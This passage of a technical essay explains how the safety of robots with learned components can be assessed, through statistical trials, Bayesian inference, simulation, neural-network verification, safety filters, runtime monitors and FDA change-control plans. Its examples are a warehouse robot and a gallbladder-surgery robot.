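The trials must also come from real use, with each kind of case appearing as often as it does in practice. Littlewood and Strigini note that engineers have no general way to test software in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Learned components make such predictions harder, as shown by the phase recognisers that lost accuracy in other hospitals.

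Someone must correctly judge whether each trial succeeded. It is easy to tell whether a motor turned, but a damaged bile duct may narrow months after the operation, and Mullens and colleagues counted repairs up to a year later. A trial that records only the day of surgery would count some injuries as successes. In the warehouse, the accident log won't show that a robot failed to detect a worker if the worker stepped out of its way. False alarms are also hard to judge. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, using a model that may be wrong.

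Finally, the system must stay the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that test evidence supports a reliability claim only for the version tested. If a company retrains its warehouse detector every three months, a fleet of 50 robots collects about 110,000 hours with each version, less than 4 per cent of the three million it needs. Collecting all three million before the next update would take almost 1,400 robots.

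Conventional software can violate all four premises too. Learning makes the first three harder to satisfy because a detector's failures tend to cluster around particular people, tissues and cameras. The fourth fails whenever the manufacturer retrains the component. Freezing the component prevents this but leaves known weaknesses in place.

### Giving credit for earlier evidence

A manufacturer usually has evidence from bench tests, simulations and similar products, which Bayesian statistics can combine with the trial results. The standard method requires a full prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the trials begin. Few engineers could justify such a distribution, and when failures are rare, the conclusion depends heavily on its shape.

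Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) require only a statement such as "we are 90 per cent confident that the failure rate is at most ε", along with a floor below which the rate cannot realistically fall. Of all the prior distributions that fit the statement, they use the one that gives the least support to the safety claim. For trials without failure, this worst case puts the favourable belief exactly at ε and the rest just above the limit p, where a robot is unacceptable but as likely as possible to pass. If θ is the initial confidence, the number of clean trials needed to reach 95 per cent confidence is approximately

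n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ)/(p − ε).

For the gallbladder robot, let the limit p be 0.3 per cent and the design goal ε be 0.03 per cent.

| Initial confidence that the robot meets the design goal | Clean operations needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 1,900 |
| 50% | About 1,090 |
| 90% | About 280 |
| 95% | None |

The last row shows that the savings come from the assessor's initial confidence. An assessor who is already 95 per cent confident does not need the trials, and one who is 90 per cent confident needs them only to become slightly more confident. Zhao and colleagues calculated that a claim about fatal crashes of driverless cars requires 69 million miles without such a crash if initial confidence is 90 per cent and 476 million if it is 10 per cent, compared with 275 million by the classical method.

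The initial confidence therefore needs good evidence of its own. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, which engineers can verify by established methods. A warehouse robot with a laser scanner has such a subsystem, but the gallbladder robot doesn't, because no simple device can tell the cystic duct from the common bile duct. The method therefore saves more testing for robots like the warehouse robot, whose safety depends less on the learned component.

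A good development record does not justify much confidence either. Few developers of surgical robots have ten sufficiently reliable products. Even a method that has produced ten in ten attempts has only an 11 in 12 chance of producing another, by a formula that Littlewood and Strigini use, if we knew nothing about the method beforehand.

The conservative method also requires much more testing after a single injury. Suppose the assessor with 90 per cent initial confidence accepts that the injury rate could be as low as one in a million, and one injury occurs. The number of operations required then rises from about 280 to about 2,900. A nearly perfect robot would almost never injure anyone, so the injury is strong evidence that this one is not nearly perfect, and the worst-case calculation gives that evidence full weight.

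Poor records can conceal this effect. Salako and Muhammad analysed a driving monitor that can either miss a danger or raise a false alarm. Under one set of initial beliefs, an assessor who knew only that "a failure" had occurred could regain confidence after enough further failure-free operation, but one who knew which kind of failure it was never could. A warehouse company should therefore log missed people and needless stops separately, even if its safety target combines them.

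Evidence from an older version can count towards a new one, but the new version may still need extensive testing. Zhao and colleagues considered a car that had driven 69 million clean miles, just enough for their claim. If engineers are 99 per cent confident that an update has made the car no worse, the new version needs another 19 million miles. At 80 per cent confidence it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the original needed. It needs these extra miles because the initial 90 per cent confidence was in the old version's design goal, and applies to the new version only through the weaker belief that nothing got worse.

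### Making rare events common

Simulation lets engineers test a robot in dangerous situations more often than those situations occur in a warehouse. Suppose a worker crouches half hidden behind a rack in one encounter in 10,000, and the robot fails in 1 per cent of these encounters but in no others. It then fails in one encounter in a million on average, so engineers who simulated ordinary traffic would need millions of runs to see a few failures.

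In importance sampling, they deliberately include the dangerous situation more often and correct for this afterwards. If half of 2,000 runs have a crouching worker, the engineers can expect about ten failures. They have made the situation 5,000 times as common as in reality, so each failure counts as 1/5,000:

(10 × 1/5,000)/2,000 = 1/1,000,000.

The testers get the right answer from 2,000 runs, but only if they are right that workers crouch there in one encounter in 10,000. If the true figure is one in 1,000, the robot is ten times as dangerous as they calculated. They also had to know that crouching workers were a problem, and the simulated worker had to look real enough to make the detector fail as it would with a real one. More runs cannot reveal a dangerous situation that the simulator cannot produce.

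Splitting divides a rare failure into steps. Engineers might find that the robot comes within 2 metres of an undetected person in one simulated run in 100. They restart many runs from those moments and find that one in 100 gets within 1 metre, then restart from there and find that one in 100 ends in a collision. Multiplying the three gives one in a million, and no step needs more than a few thousand runs. This works if failures develop gradually, but a duct detector that marks the wrong tube with high confidence provides no intermediate steps to restart from.

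*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) proposes building such methods into a general standard of proof for robots and other machines controlled by AI. The paper argues that proving a complex robot safe in every situation is impractical, and that ordinary simulation results are too unreliable. Under its proposed standard, "provable probabilistic safety", developers would prove that the probability of failure is below a stated threshold, such as one failure in a billion flight hours for aircraft or one in 10,000 items for robots that handle objects.

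Developers would first use formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs about the system's behaviour, to identify a set of situations in which it cannot fail. For everything else, they would have to show that

observed failure rate + sampling error + robot error + environment error < threshold.

The sampling error comes from running a finite number of simulations. The robot error arises because the simulated robot behaves differently from the real one, and the environment error arises because the simulated surroundings differ from the real ones. Listing the errors separately is useful because a report of ten million simulated encounters without a failure usually accounts for only the sampling error.

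The other two are difficult to quantify. If the threshold is one failure in a million encounters, the developers have to show that the simulator distorts the failure rate by less than that. A direct comparison would need millions of real encounters, which is the testing they hoped to avoid. He and colleagues suggest improving simulators with real data and estimating the gap statistically, but they describe this as a challenge and offer a roadmap rather than a worked proof for a real robot. They also say that developers must repeat the proof after each update, and they know of no effective solution for updates that is used in practice. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that cheap computing makes enormous numbers of tests possible, but leaves doubt about the test equipment and the rule for judging the results.

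### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are more common than collisions, so engineers can try to estimate the collision rate from the near-miss rate. Suppose a warehouse robot logs its smallest distance from a person in each of 100,000 encounters. It comes within 60 centimetres 1,000 times, within 40 centimetres 100 times and within 20 centimetres 10 times. The count falls tenfold for every 20 centimetres closer, so a simple extrapolation to zero distance gives an estimate of one collision.

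Extreme value theory gives this reasoning a firmer basis by showing that, under certain conditions, the largest or smallest values in a long series follow one of a small family of curves. Engineers fit such a curve to the near misses and use it to estimate the probability that the distance reaches zero. He et al. warn that the conditions often do not hold, and that errors in the fitted curve carry over into the estimated probability.

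For a learned component, the more serious assumption is that collisions have the same causes as near misses. Most close approaches in the log may come from slightly late braking, which varies smoothly. If the detector also fails completely for one person in 50,000, and none of these people gets out of the way, that adds two collisions per 100,000 encounters and triples the true rate. These collisions could not be predicted from the log of late braking. Near misses are therefore better evidence about brakes and delays than about recognition. They can still reveal a problem long before anyone is hurt, if someone investigates the cause of each one.

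### Benefit against risk

Medical treatments have never had to meet the bounds in the table above. If no patient in a 300-person trial dies from a treatment, its death rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, yet regulators and doctors may accept it because the disease would do more harm. Littlewood and Strigini argued similarly in 1993 that human surgery fails often enough that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce the overall risk, partly by operating where human surgeons cannot.

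A simple calculation shows when this reasoning helps. If a treatment spares a share b of patients from a serious harm, and n clean trials limit the robot's own rate of equally serious harm to about 3/n, patients come out ahead as long as

3/n < b, so n > 3/b.

A robot might treat strokes in a remote hospital with no specialist. If treatment saves 10 per cent of patients from death or severe disability, 30 operations without an error would be just enough by this measure, and 300 would leave a wide margin. Regulators would still want to confirm the 10 per cent benefit in a proper trial, but they would not need thousands of patients to rule out rare errors.

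The gallbladder robot does not qualify for a smaller trial on these grounds. Surgeons already perform the operation and injure the bile duct in 0.28 per cent of patients. Even a perfect robot could prevent only those injuries, so b is 0.0028 and n is about 1,070, which is practically the number needed to match the human rate. The manufacturer could argue for a smaller trial only by showing another substantial benefit.

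Surgeon-controlled robots show how hard that comparison can be. *Robotic Cholecystectomy* (Mukadam, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports that surgeons at individual hospitals switched to open surgery in fewer than 1 per cent of robotic gallbladder removals, compared with 2 to 3 per cent of ordinary keyhole ones. Mullens and colleagues found bile duct injuries that needed surgical repair in 0.72 per cent of robotic operations and 0.23 per cent of keyhole ones. These figures suggest that 1,000 robotic operations would lead to at least ten fewer open operations than 1,000 keyhole ones but about five more serious injuries, a trade many patients would refuse. But Mukadam and colleagues also cite series in which experienced surgeons had major injury rates of 0.0 to 0.1 per cent, so the extra injuries may come largely from surgeons who are still learning to use the robot.

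To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the Medicare data, a trial would need about 3,100 patients in each group. Smaller trials before sale would probably miss it. The manufacturer and hospitals therefore have to count injuries after a surgical robot is accepted on the balance of benefit and risk, and patients need to know, when they consent, how uncertain the injury rate still is.

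A surgical patient accepts a risk once, in return for treatment, but a worker in a warehouse aisle meets the robot every day and cannot weigh up each encounter. At 20 encounters a day, a collision rate of 0.3 per cent, comparable to the surgical injury rate, would mean 15 collisions a year for each worker. The benefits of faster deliveries go mainly to the company and its customers, and they do not compensate a worker with a crushed foot. It therefore makes sense to hold the stop function to an absolute limit on dangerous failures, regardless of how much money the robot makes for the company.

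The company has a better argument if the robots replace forklift trucks that hit the same workers more often, because the comparison is then between two risks to the same people, as it is for a patient. That argument would justify replacing the forklifts, but not leaving out a laser scanner that could make the robots even safer.

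## Proofs, safety filters and runtime monitors

Because it is hard to show by testing that failures are rare, engineers also try to limit what a learned component can do, whatever it learned in training. Before the robot goes into service, they can prove that the component's output always stays within certain bounds, without changing how the robot behaves. They can add a safety filter, a simpler component that overrides individual commands from a learned controller when they would break a stated limit, while the robot carries on. They can also add a runtime monitor, which checks the system during operation and interrupts normal operation with a safe response when an assumption fails.

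### Proving what a network can output

The standard example of such a proof concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It compares the aircraft's course with that of another aircraft and either advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right or reports "clear of conflict". Its designers stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for the computers on older aircraft, so engineers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

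Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can still give bad advice for an input between two tested ones. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) therefore looked for proofs that cover every input in a given range. They proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead, within set ranges of distance, angle and speed.

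Each network contains 300 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum x of its inputs and outputs max(0, x), which is x if x is positive (the unit is "on") and zero otherwise (the unit is "off"). If we knew which units were on, the network would reduce to linear equations, which computers solve quickly. But there are 2³⁰⁰ possible on-off combinations, far too many to try.

A network with two units shows how a solver avoids most of them. Suppose it sets a robot's speed from the distance d to an obstacle, in metres:

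speed = max(0, d − 0.5) − max(0, d − 2.5).

We want to prove that the speed never exceeds 0.5 metres per second when d is between 0 and 1. The solver first calculates the range of each unit's x. For the unit on the right, d − 2.5 lies between −2.5 and −1.5, so the unit is always off and the solver can drop it. For the unit on the left, d − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the unit can be off or on and the solver has to check each case. If the unit is off, the speed is 0. If it is on, the speed is d − 0.5, which is at most 0.5. The speed limit holds in both cases, so it holds for every distance in the range.

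Katz and colleagues' solver looks for an input that breaks the statement. To put off splitting, it first allows a unit's input and output to disagree, then repairs the mismatch, and splits only after repairing the same unit five times. Once it had split on about a tenth of the units, the calculated ranges were often enough to determine the cases for all the others. If every branch ends in a contradiction, no input breaks the statement. Otherwise the solver produces an input that does, and anyone can check it by running the network.

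The solver took about 110 hours to prove, for 41 networks, a statement about the score a network gives "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. It ran out of time on the other four. A second statement, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice in similar conditions, failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. The team later judged this acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so the fault was in the written requirement. A third statement failed because a network disagreed with the lookup table, and the team planned to retrain that network.

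### How large a network the tools can handle

Researchers have compared verification tools in an annual competition since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the time limit of about two minutes per problem. The statement being checked held in 139 problems, and in the other 47 the tools found an input for which it was false. Many problems took about two seconds. One of the three tools, Vibecheck, came second overall. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code.

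The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 statements about it. Factors other than size also make verification difficult: on another, smaller image classifier, with 3.6 million parameters, the best tool left 22 of 200 problems open.

The statements proved about large networks are also much weaker. The five inputs of an ACAS Xu network are physical quantities (a distance, two angles and two speeds), so "the intruder is directly ahead" can be written as a set of inequalities. An image network takes in thousands of pixel values, and nobody can write "the picture contains a person" as inequalities on pixels. Researchers instead start from one picture and prove that small changes to its pixels do not change the result. In one benchmark,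 the tools had to prove that a simplified object detector would still find the object in a picture after such changes, and the best tool succeeded in 66 of 72 cases. In a warehouse, such a proof would show that the detector finds a particular worker in one picture and in all nearly identical ones, but not that it still finds the worker once the worker has taken another step.

In another benchmark, an indoor robot's classifier has to give the same answer when its camera moves slightly. The best tools proved this in 93 of 100 cases, but the movements can be as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, which a warehouse robot at full speed covers in 5 millionths of a second.

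Researchers have partly worked around the missing definition by attaching a learned image generator to the input of a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that vary the surroundings, so a tool can prove statements about every position in a range. Nine tools settled all 60 problems of this kind. But the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, so someone still has to show that these include what a real camera would see.

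### Rounding, wrong answers and time

A proof usually treats the network's numbers as exact, but a computer rounds them, so a unit whose input is almost zero may be off in the proof and on in the robot. The solver also rounds. Katz and colleagues checked the accumulated error after every 5,000 steps and corrected it when it exceeded one millionth, but they acknowledged that this does not guarantee a correct answer. Ladner and colleagues note that rounding also affects counterexamples, since an input that only just violates a statement on one computer may not violate it on another.

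Verification tools can have bugs too. The tool that came fourth in the competition gave 94 answers that the judges counted as incorrect, and even the winner gave one. Some errors probably go unnoticed, because the judges accept a tool's claim that a statement is true unless another tool finds an input that makes it false. On one benchmark, a low-ranked tool claimed to have proved all 200 statements, while the winner proved 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most of the false statements that could have exposed a mistake. The organisers would eventually like every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, and a manufacturer that relies on verification for a robot should want this too.

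A correct proof about single outputs is not enough to show that a machine will be safe when it follows them one after another. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) argues that a guarantee has to include how the aircraft moves over time. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that nobody had proved that the ACAS Xu networks prevent a collision from every starting position. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) then gave a starting position from which they cause one. Two aircraft are at the same height, about 19 kilometres apart, and the slower one has already cleared the other's path. After several "clear of conflict" reports, the network advises the slower aircraft to turn right. The turn eventually takes it back into the other's path and the two collide, which would not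 have happened without the system.

These limits rule out proving that the gallbladder robot never cuts the common bile duct, which is the proof that would matter most. Its developers could still prove narrower statements, for example that a small network controlling the scissors never commands more than a set speed, although a filter could enforce that speed limit more simply.

### Switching to a simpler controller

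In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture for using software that engineers cannot fully verify. It combines a high-performance controller, a simpler controller that engineers can verify, and a switch between them. The high-performance controller, which can be learned, normally drives the machine. The switch gives control to the simpler one before the machine reaches a state from which that controller could no longer bring it to safety.

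This works only if the switch acts early enough. The warehouse robot in the first example needs 1.8 metres to stop from 2 metres per second. If the switch checks the distance ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.2 metres before the next check, so the switch has to act when an obstacle is 2 metres away. If it waited until 1.9 metres, the robot could hit the obstacle even with a verified brake controller.

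A safety filter can slow a robot gradually, and only as much as safety requires. A robot that instead braked fully each time it came within 2 metres of a rack would get little work done.

### A speed limit that falls with distance

Many such filters use a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The filter permits only commands that satisfy

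dh/dt ≥ −k × h,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and k is a constant that engineers choose. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As it approaches zero, it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. A robot that starts out safe and always satisfies the condition therefore stays safe.

For a robot driving straight at a fixed obstacle, let h be the distance d minus a margin m. The distance shrinks at the robot's speed v, so the condition becomes

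v ≤ k × (d − m).

With k at 1 per second and a margin of 0.5 metres, the robot may travel at 2 metres per second when the obstacle is 2.5 metres away and at 0.5 metres per second when it is 1 metre away. At 1 metre, the filter leaves the learned planner's command unchanged if it is 0.3 metres per second, but reduces a command of 2 metres per second to 0.5. The robot keeps approaching the 0.5-metre margin but never crosses it.

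The robot must be able to brake hard enough to stay within the limit. A robot moving exactly at the limit has to slow at a rate of k × v, which is 2 metres per second squared at full speed. The robot with a tall load from an earlier section can slow at only 1 metre per second squared, so its engineers would have to halve k, and it would then have to start slowing 4.5 metres from the obstacle.

If a worker walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the gap shrinks at the sum of their speeds, so the robot's speed limit drops to k × (d − m) − 1.6. At a distance of 2.5 metres, the robot may then travel at only 0.4 metres per second, and below 2.1 metres it would have to back away. If a worker steps out from behind a rack 1 metre ahead of a robot at full speed, the robot is already over its limit and the guarantee no longer holds.

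The distance in the formula is the true distance, but the filter has only a measurement. Suppose the sensor reads 0.3 metres too far. The filter then allows

v = k × (d + 0.3 − 0.5) = k × (d − 0.2),

so the robot settles 0.2 metres from the obstacle instead of 0.5. An error of 0.6 metres would let it touch the obstacle at 0.1 metres per second. Engineers can add the largest expected error to the margin. With a margin of 0.8 metres, the robot keeps at least 0.5 metres away even when the sensor reads 0.3 metres too far, but it stays 1.1 metres away when the sensor reads 0.3 metres too near, which may be too much for a narrow aisle. No margin helps if the sensor misses the worker completely, because the filter then has no distance to use.

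### Forbidden regions in surgery

In surgery, engineers can use the same mathematics to keep an instrument out of a forbidden region, such as the space around a major blood vessel. For a spherical region with centre c and radius r, h is the squared distance from the instrument tip to c, minus r². Of the movements that satisfy the condition, the filter selects the one closest to the policy's command. It leaves the command unchanged when the instrument is far from the region, and makes the instrument slide around the edge when it is near.

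*SSP* (Hu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tests such a filter, the Safety-guaranteed Surgical Policy, in four simulated exercises: reaching a needle, picking one up, retrieving gauze and moving a block between pegs. A sphere or cylinder near the path served as the forbidden region. Three kinds of controller performed each exercise 60 times with and without the filter.

| Controller | Runs that entered the region, unfiltered | Runs that entered the region, filtered |
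|---|---|---|
| Policy learned by trial and reward, guided by demonstrations | 50–98% | 0% |
| Policy learned by imitation | 58–100% | 0–18% |
| Conventional path follower | 47–100% | 0–17% |

The ranges cover the eight combinations of exercise and region. The team then tested the policy trained by reinforcement learning on a da Vinci Research Kit, with needles and gauze. It entered the forbidden region in all ten trials without the filter and in none of the ten with it. By the formula in the previous section, ten trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent.

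The filter greatly reduced the danger, but 18 per cent falls well short of the guarantee its name implies. Hu and colleagues prove that the robot stays out of the region, under certain assumptions. To apply the condition, the filter must predict how the arm will respond to each command, and the team trained a neural network to do this from 100 demonstrations per exercise. The proof assumes that the network's error never exceeds the largest error measured. To make this more plausible, a second constraint keeps the arm close to positions from the demonstrations. Since some filtered runs still entered the region, at least one assumption must have failed in those runs. Later errors can exceed the largest one measured, and the real controller acts in steps, while the proof treats time as continuous.

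Filtering also reduced performance. With a cylinder in the way, the imitation policy entered the region in 5 per cent of filtered runs and picked up the needle safely in 12 per cent. In the remaining 83 per cent it did neither. A surgeon would have to take over in each of those runs, which is less tolerable while clipping an artery than while picking up a needle from a table.

All these regions had fixed shapes and positions that the team supplied in advance, and the filter limited only the position of the instrument's tip, not the position of the shaft behind it or the force on tissue. For the gallbladder robot, the obvious forbidden region is the common bile duct. The cystic duct joins it close to where the robot has to clip, and both ducts move as the patient breathes, so a region large enough to allow for the movement may include the clipping site. A more serious problem is that the robot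 has to find the common bile duct before it can avoid it. If the duct detector swaps the two ducts, the filter will keep the scissors away from the cystic duct and let them cut the common bile duct. Hu and colleagues list finding the regions from camera images as future work.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Some runtime monitors are as simple as a filter. Farrell and colleagues describe a project in which a monitor checks that an overhead robot in a simulated warehouse keeps its distance from a human operator. In another project, on a robot arm for grasping space debris, researchers deliberately introduced faults and confirmed that the monitors could detect them. Their tests on physical hardware revealed problems with requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation.

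It is harder to monitor whether a learned component is receiving the kind of input it was trained on. A person detector trained on daytime pictures may fail at night. Hodge and colleagues call this a covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. The robot itself may also cause the shift, for example if its camera starts to produce blurred pictures.

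One common method uses the network's internal description of a picture, a list of several hundred numbers. Engineers store these lists for the training pictures. In operation, the monitor measures how far each new picture's list is from the nearest stored ones and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. A simpler method raises an alarm when the network assigns a low probability to its answer, but a network can assign a high probability even when the picture shows something that was absent from its training data.

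A low threshold catches more unfamiliar pictures but also produces more false alarms. Liang, Li and Srikant measured this trade-off on small photographs in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2018). In one comparison, they set the thresholds so that 5 per cent of familiar pictures caused a false alarm. The simple method based on the network's probability then missed 34.7 per cent of the unfamiliar pictures, and their improved method missed 4.3 per cent.

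The improved method sounds good until one puts it on a robot. With ten pictures a second, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent means a needless alarm every two seconds on average. If one picture in 10,000 really is unfamiliar, the share of alarms that are justified is

(0.957 × 0.0001)/(0.957 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.2 per cent,

or about one in 520. Nobody would leave such a monitor switched on. Engineers can require an alarm to last for a full second before the robot reacts, which removes most brief false alarms, but at full speed the robot travels 2 metres in that second. The photographs in such tests also come from different collections and differ from each other more obviously than a healthy bile duct does from an inflamed one, so performance in surgery could well be worse.

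A detector may also handle an unfamiliar picture correctly, such as one showing a new uniform, and fail on a picture that looks ordinary. Such failures are a particular risk for the gallbladder robot. When a surgeon pulls on the gallbladder, the common bile duct can line up with it and look just like a cystic duct. A monitor that compares the picture with thousands of ordinary cystic ducts would not flag it. Visual illusions caused nearly all the injuries in the analysis cited earlier.

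### What a safe response is

An alarm is useful only if the robot can then do something safer than continuing. The warehouse robot can usually stop, although a sudden stop may tip its load and a stationary robot may block an escape route. Flying machines cannot simply stop, so they need another response. Farrell and colleagues describe a drone that inspects underground mines and has to retrace its path and land if it loses its signal. Its developers had to analyse that return flight for hazards too, including collisions with the mine's equipment and, at worst, an explosion.

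In surgery, the safest response changes from one moment to the next.

| Moment of the alarm | Probably the safest response | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument approaching the duct, jaws open | Stop and wait for the surgeon | Breathing pushes tissue against the instrument |
| Scissors halfway through an artery, clips in place | Finish the cut | A badly seated clip comes off |
| Gripper holding a bleeding vessel | Keep the grip and move gently with the tissue | The vessel tears if the arm holds still too rigidly |
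| Electric current on | Switch off the current, then stop | The hot tip is still touching tissue |

If a surgical instrument released a bleeding vessel whenever its monitor raised an alarm, false alarms would injure patients. Cutting power to every motor, as on the warehouse robot, could also release the vessel if the gripper needs power to stay closed.

The right response to an alarm depends on what the robot is doing at the time. The conventional parts of the robot can measure whether the jaws are closed and the current is on, but not whether the jaws hold a bleeding vessel or a loose piece of fat. The software that recognises the phase of an operation can also be wrong, as it usually was in Yee and colleagues' appendix study. If the robot hands control to the surgeon, it does not have to choose a response, but this works only if it can stay safe until the surgeon is ready.

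### Is a correct guard enough?

Manufacturers often argue that nobody needs to trust a learned component if the filter or monitor around it (the guard) is correct. This approach is attractive because engineers can verify a guard of a few hundred lines by established methods, and can retrain the learned component without repeating all the safety work. To be correct in this sense, the guard must meet several conditions besides being free of programming errors.

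A guard's rule must cover the harm the guard is meant to prevent. The rule "Stay 0.5 metres from every obstacle" covers crushing a worker fairly well, but it does not prevent the robot from dropping a box on someone or parking in front of a fire door. The rule "Keep the scissors out of this sphere" prevents injury only to what is inside the sphere.

The guard must also be able to act in time. Every command must pass through it, so that the learned component cannot control the motors directly. The robot must start from a state that the guard can recover from, and its brakes must be as good as the calculation assumes. The guard's fallback response must itself be safe, which is usually the case for a warehouse robot but only sometimes for a surgical one.

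Its information about the world must be right as well, and this is where the argument most often breaks down. Let p be the probability that the learned part makes a dangerous error, and q the probability that the guard fails to stop that error. The combined system fails with probability

p × q.

Suppose a duct detector picks the wrong duct once in 1,000 operations. A guard that locates the ducts independently and misses one such error in 100 would reduce the rate to one in 100,000 operations. If the guard instead takes the ducts' position from the same detector, it misses every such error (q = 1), and the robot still cuts the wrong duct once in 1,000 operations. A machine-checked proof that the guard's code is correct would not change this rate.

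Designers usually respond by giving the guard its own sensor. The warehouse robot's guard uses a certified laser scanner, which can detect a leg without a learned component. With a guard like that, a manufacturer can justify using a planner that it could never verify. The planner's quality still matters because the guard occasionally fails, and a bad planner needs it more often. If the guard fails once in a million demands and the planner needs it once an hour, the robot has a dangerous failure about every million hours. If the planner needs it 100 times an hour, the robot has one about every 10,000 hours. The manufacturer should therefore track how often the guard intervenes and treat an increase as a safety problem, even if nobody has been hurt.

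For the gallbladder robot, the closest equivalent is probably fluorescence imaging. The surgical team injects a dye called indocyanine green into a vein, the liver passes it into the bile, and the bile ducts glow under near-infrared light. The glow depends on where the bile is, not on how the tissue looks in ordinary light, so this method should fail in different situations from the duct detector. A simple guard could stop the scissors from closing on any glowing structure wider than a cystic duct should be. But thick fat and inflammation can hide the glow and also make the ordinary image hard to interpret, so the two sensors would sometimes fail together. The cystic duct and the common bile duct also both glow, and a wide cystic duct can be as wide as a narrow common bile duct. To tell them apart, the guard would have to trace where each one leads, which requires a surgeon or another learned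 component.

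## How changes to a learned component are approved

The test results, proofs and monitor settings described so far each apply to one version of a learned component. A retrained version can do better on average and still fail in a case that the old one handled correctly, so evidence for the old version doesn't automatically apply to the new one.

How often this problem arises depends on who changes the component and when. A locked model stays the same until someone replaces it. Many manufacturers sell a locked model and occasionally replace it with a version they have retrained and tested. An adaptive model keeps adjusting itself in use, for example to the cameras and patients of one hospital, so within days the robot may be running a version that nobody has tested. An adaptive duct detector would also need someone to supply the right answers. During an operation, only the surgeon who confirms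 the duct could do this, and if the surgeon approves a wrong suggestion, the detector learns the mistake.

### Forty misses fixed and ten introduced

Suppose a company tests the old and new versions of a person detector on the same 10,000 cases. The new version finds 40 people whom the old one missed, but misses 10 whom the old one found. If the old version missed 100 people, the new one misses

100 − 40 + 10 = 70.

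This is very unlikely to be luck. If the versions were equally good, the 50 cases that only one of them got right would split about evenly, and the chance that the new version got 40 or more of them right would be about 1 in 84,000.

Now suppose that the robot works in a furniture store where families collect their own goods, and that all ten new misses are children.

| | Cases | Old version's misses | New version's misses |
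|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 9,800 | 98 (1.0%) | 58 (0.6%) |
| Children | 200 | 2 (1.0%) | 12 (6.0%) |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 100 (1.0%) | 70 (0.7%) |

The new detector is six times as likely as the old one to miss a child. If children make up more than about 7.5 per cent of encounters, as they might on a Saturday, it also misses more people overall. Below that share, it misses fewer people overall, but only because the company has exposed children to more danger and adults to less, which a safety target stated as an average would not show.

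The same can happen with anatomy. In some patients, the cystic duct runs alongside the main duct for several centimetres before joining it. If all ten of a duct detector's new errors occur in such patients, the better average does not help them. The new errors may also be more serious than the old ones. In the 40 cases that the update fixed, the old detector may have found no duct, so the robot stopped and waited for the surgeon. If the new detector marks the wrong duct in the other ten, the update has prevented 40 delays but introduced ten errors that could each cause a serious injury.

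Developers can find such patterns by examining each of the 50 changed cases, provided the test set includes enough people from each group. If it included only 20 children, the same defect would add about one miss, too few to reveal a pattern.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed in 2019 that updating an AI system to a more accurate version can make the system and its user perform worse together, because the new version makes errors in cases where the user had learned to trust the old one.

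### Permission in advance

A US manufacturer normally needs a new 510(k) clearance before it makes a change that could significantly affect a cleared device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets it get permission for specific later changes when the FDA authorises the device. The first plans date from 2020, years before Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The heart-ultrasound software Caption Guidance had one of the earliest plans.

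The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. The FDA dates the current edition August 2025.

The description of modifications lists each planned change, the performance it should achieve and how often updates will come. It also states whether every device gets the same version or each hospital gets its own, and whether people or software will make the changes. The FDA recommends keeping the list to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It is willing to consider automatic updates and suggests that manufacturers set limits on them.

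The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The tests compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version. Comparison with the original limits the gradual decline described earlier. The manufacturer does not release a version that fails the criteria set in advance.

The impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of each change, both alone and combined with the other changes, including its effects on the device's hardware and other software.

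The FDA illustrates this with a hypothetical hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original's. In one scenario, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new submission to claim this ability, because the plan contains no method for testing it.

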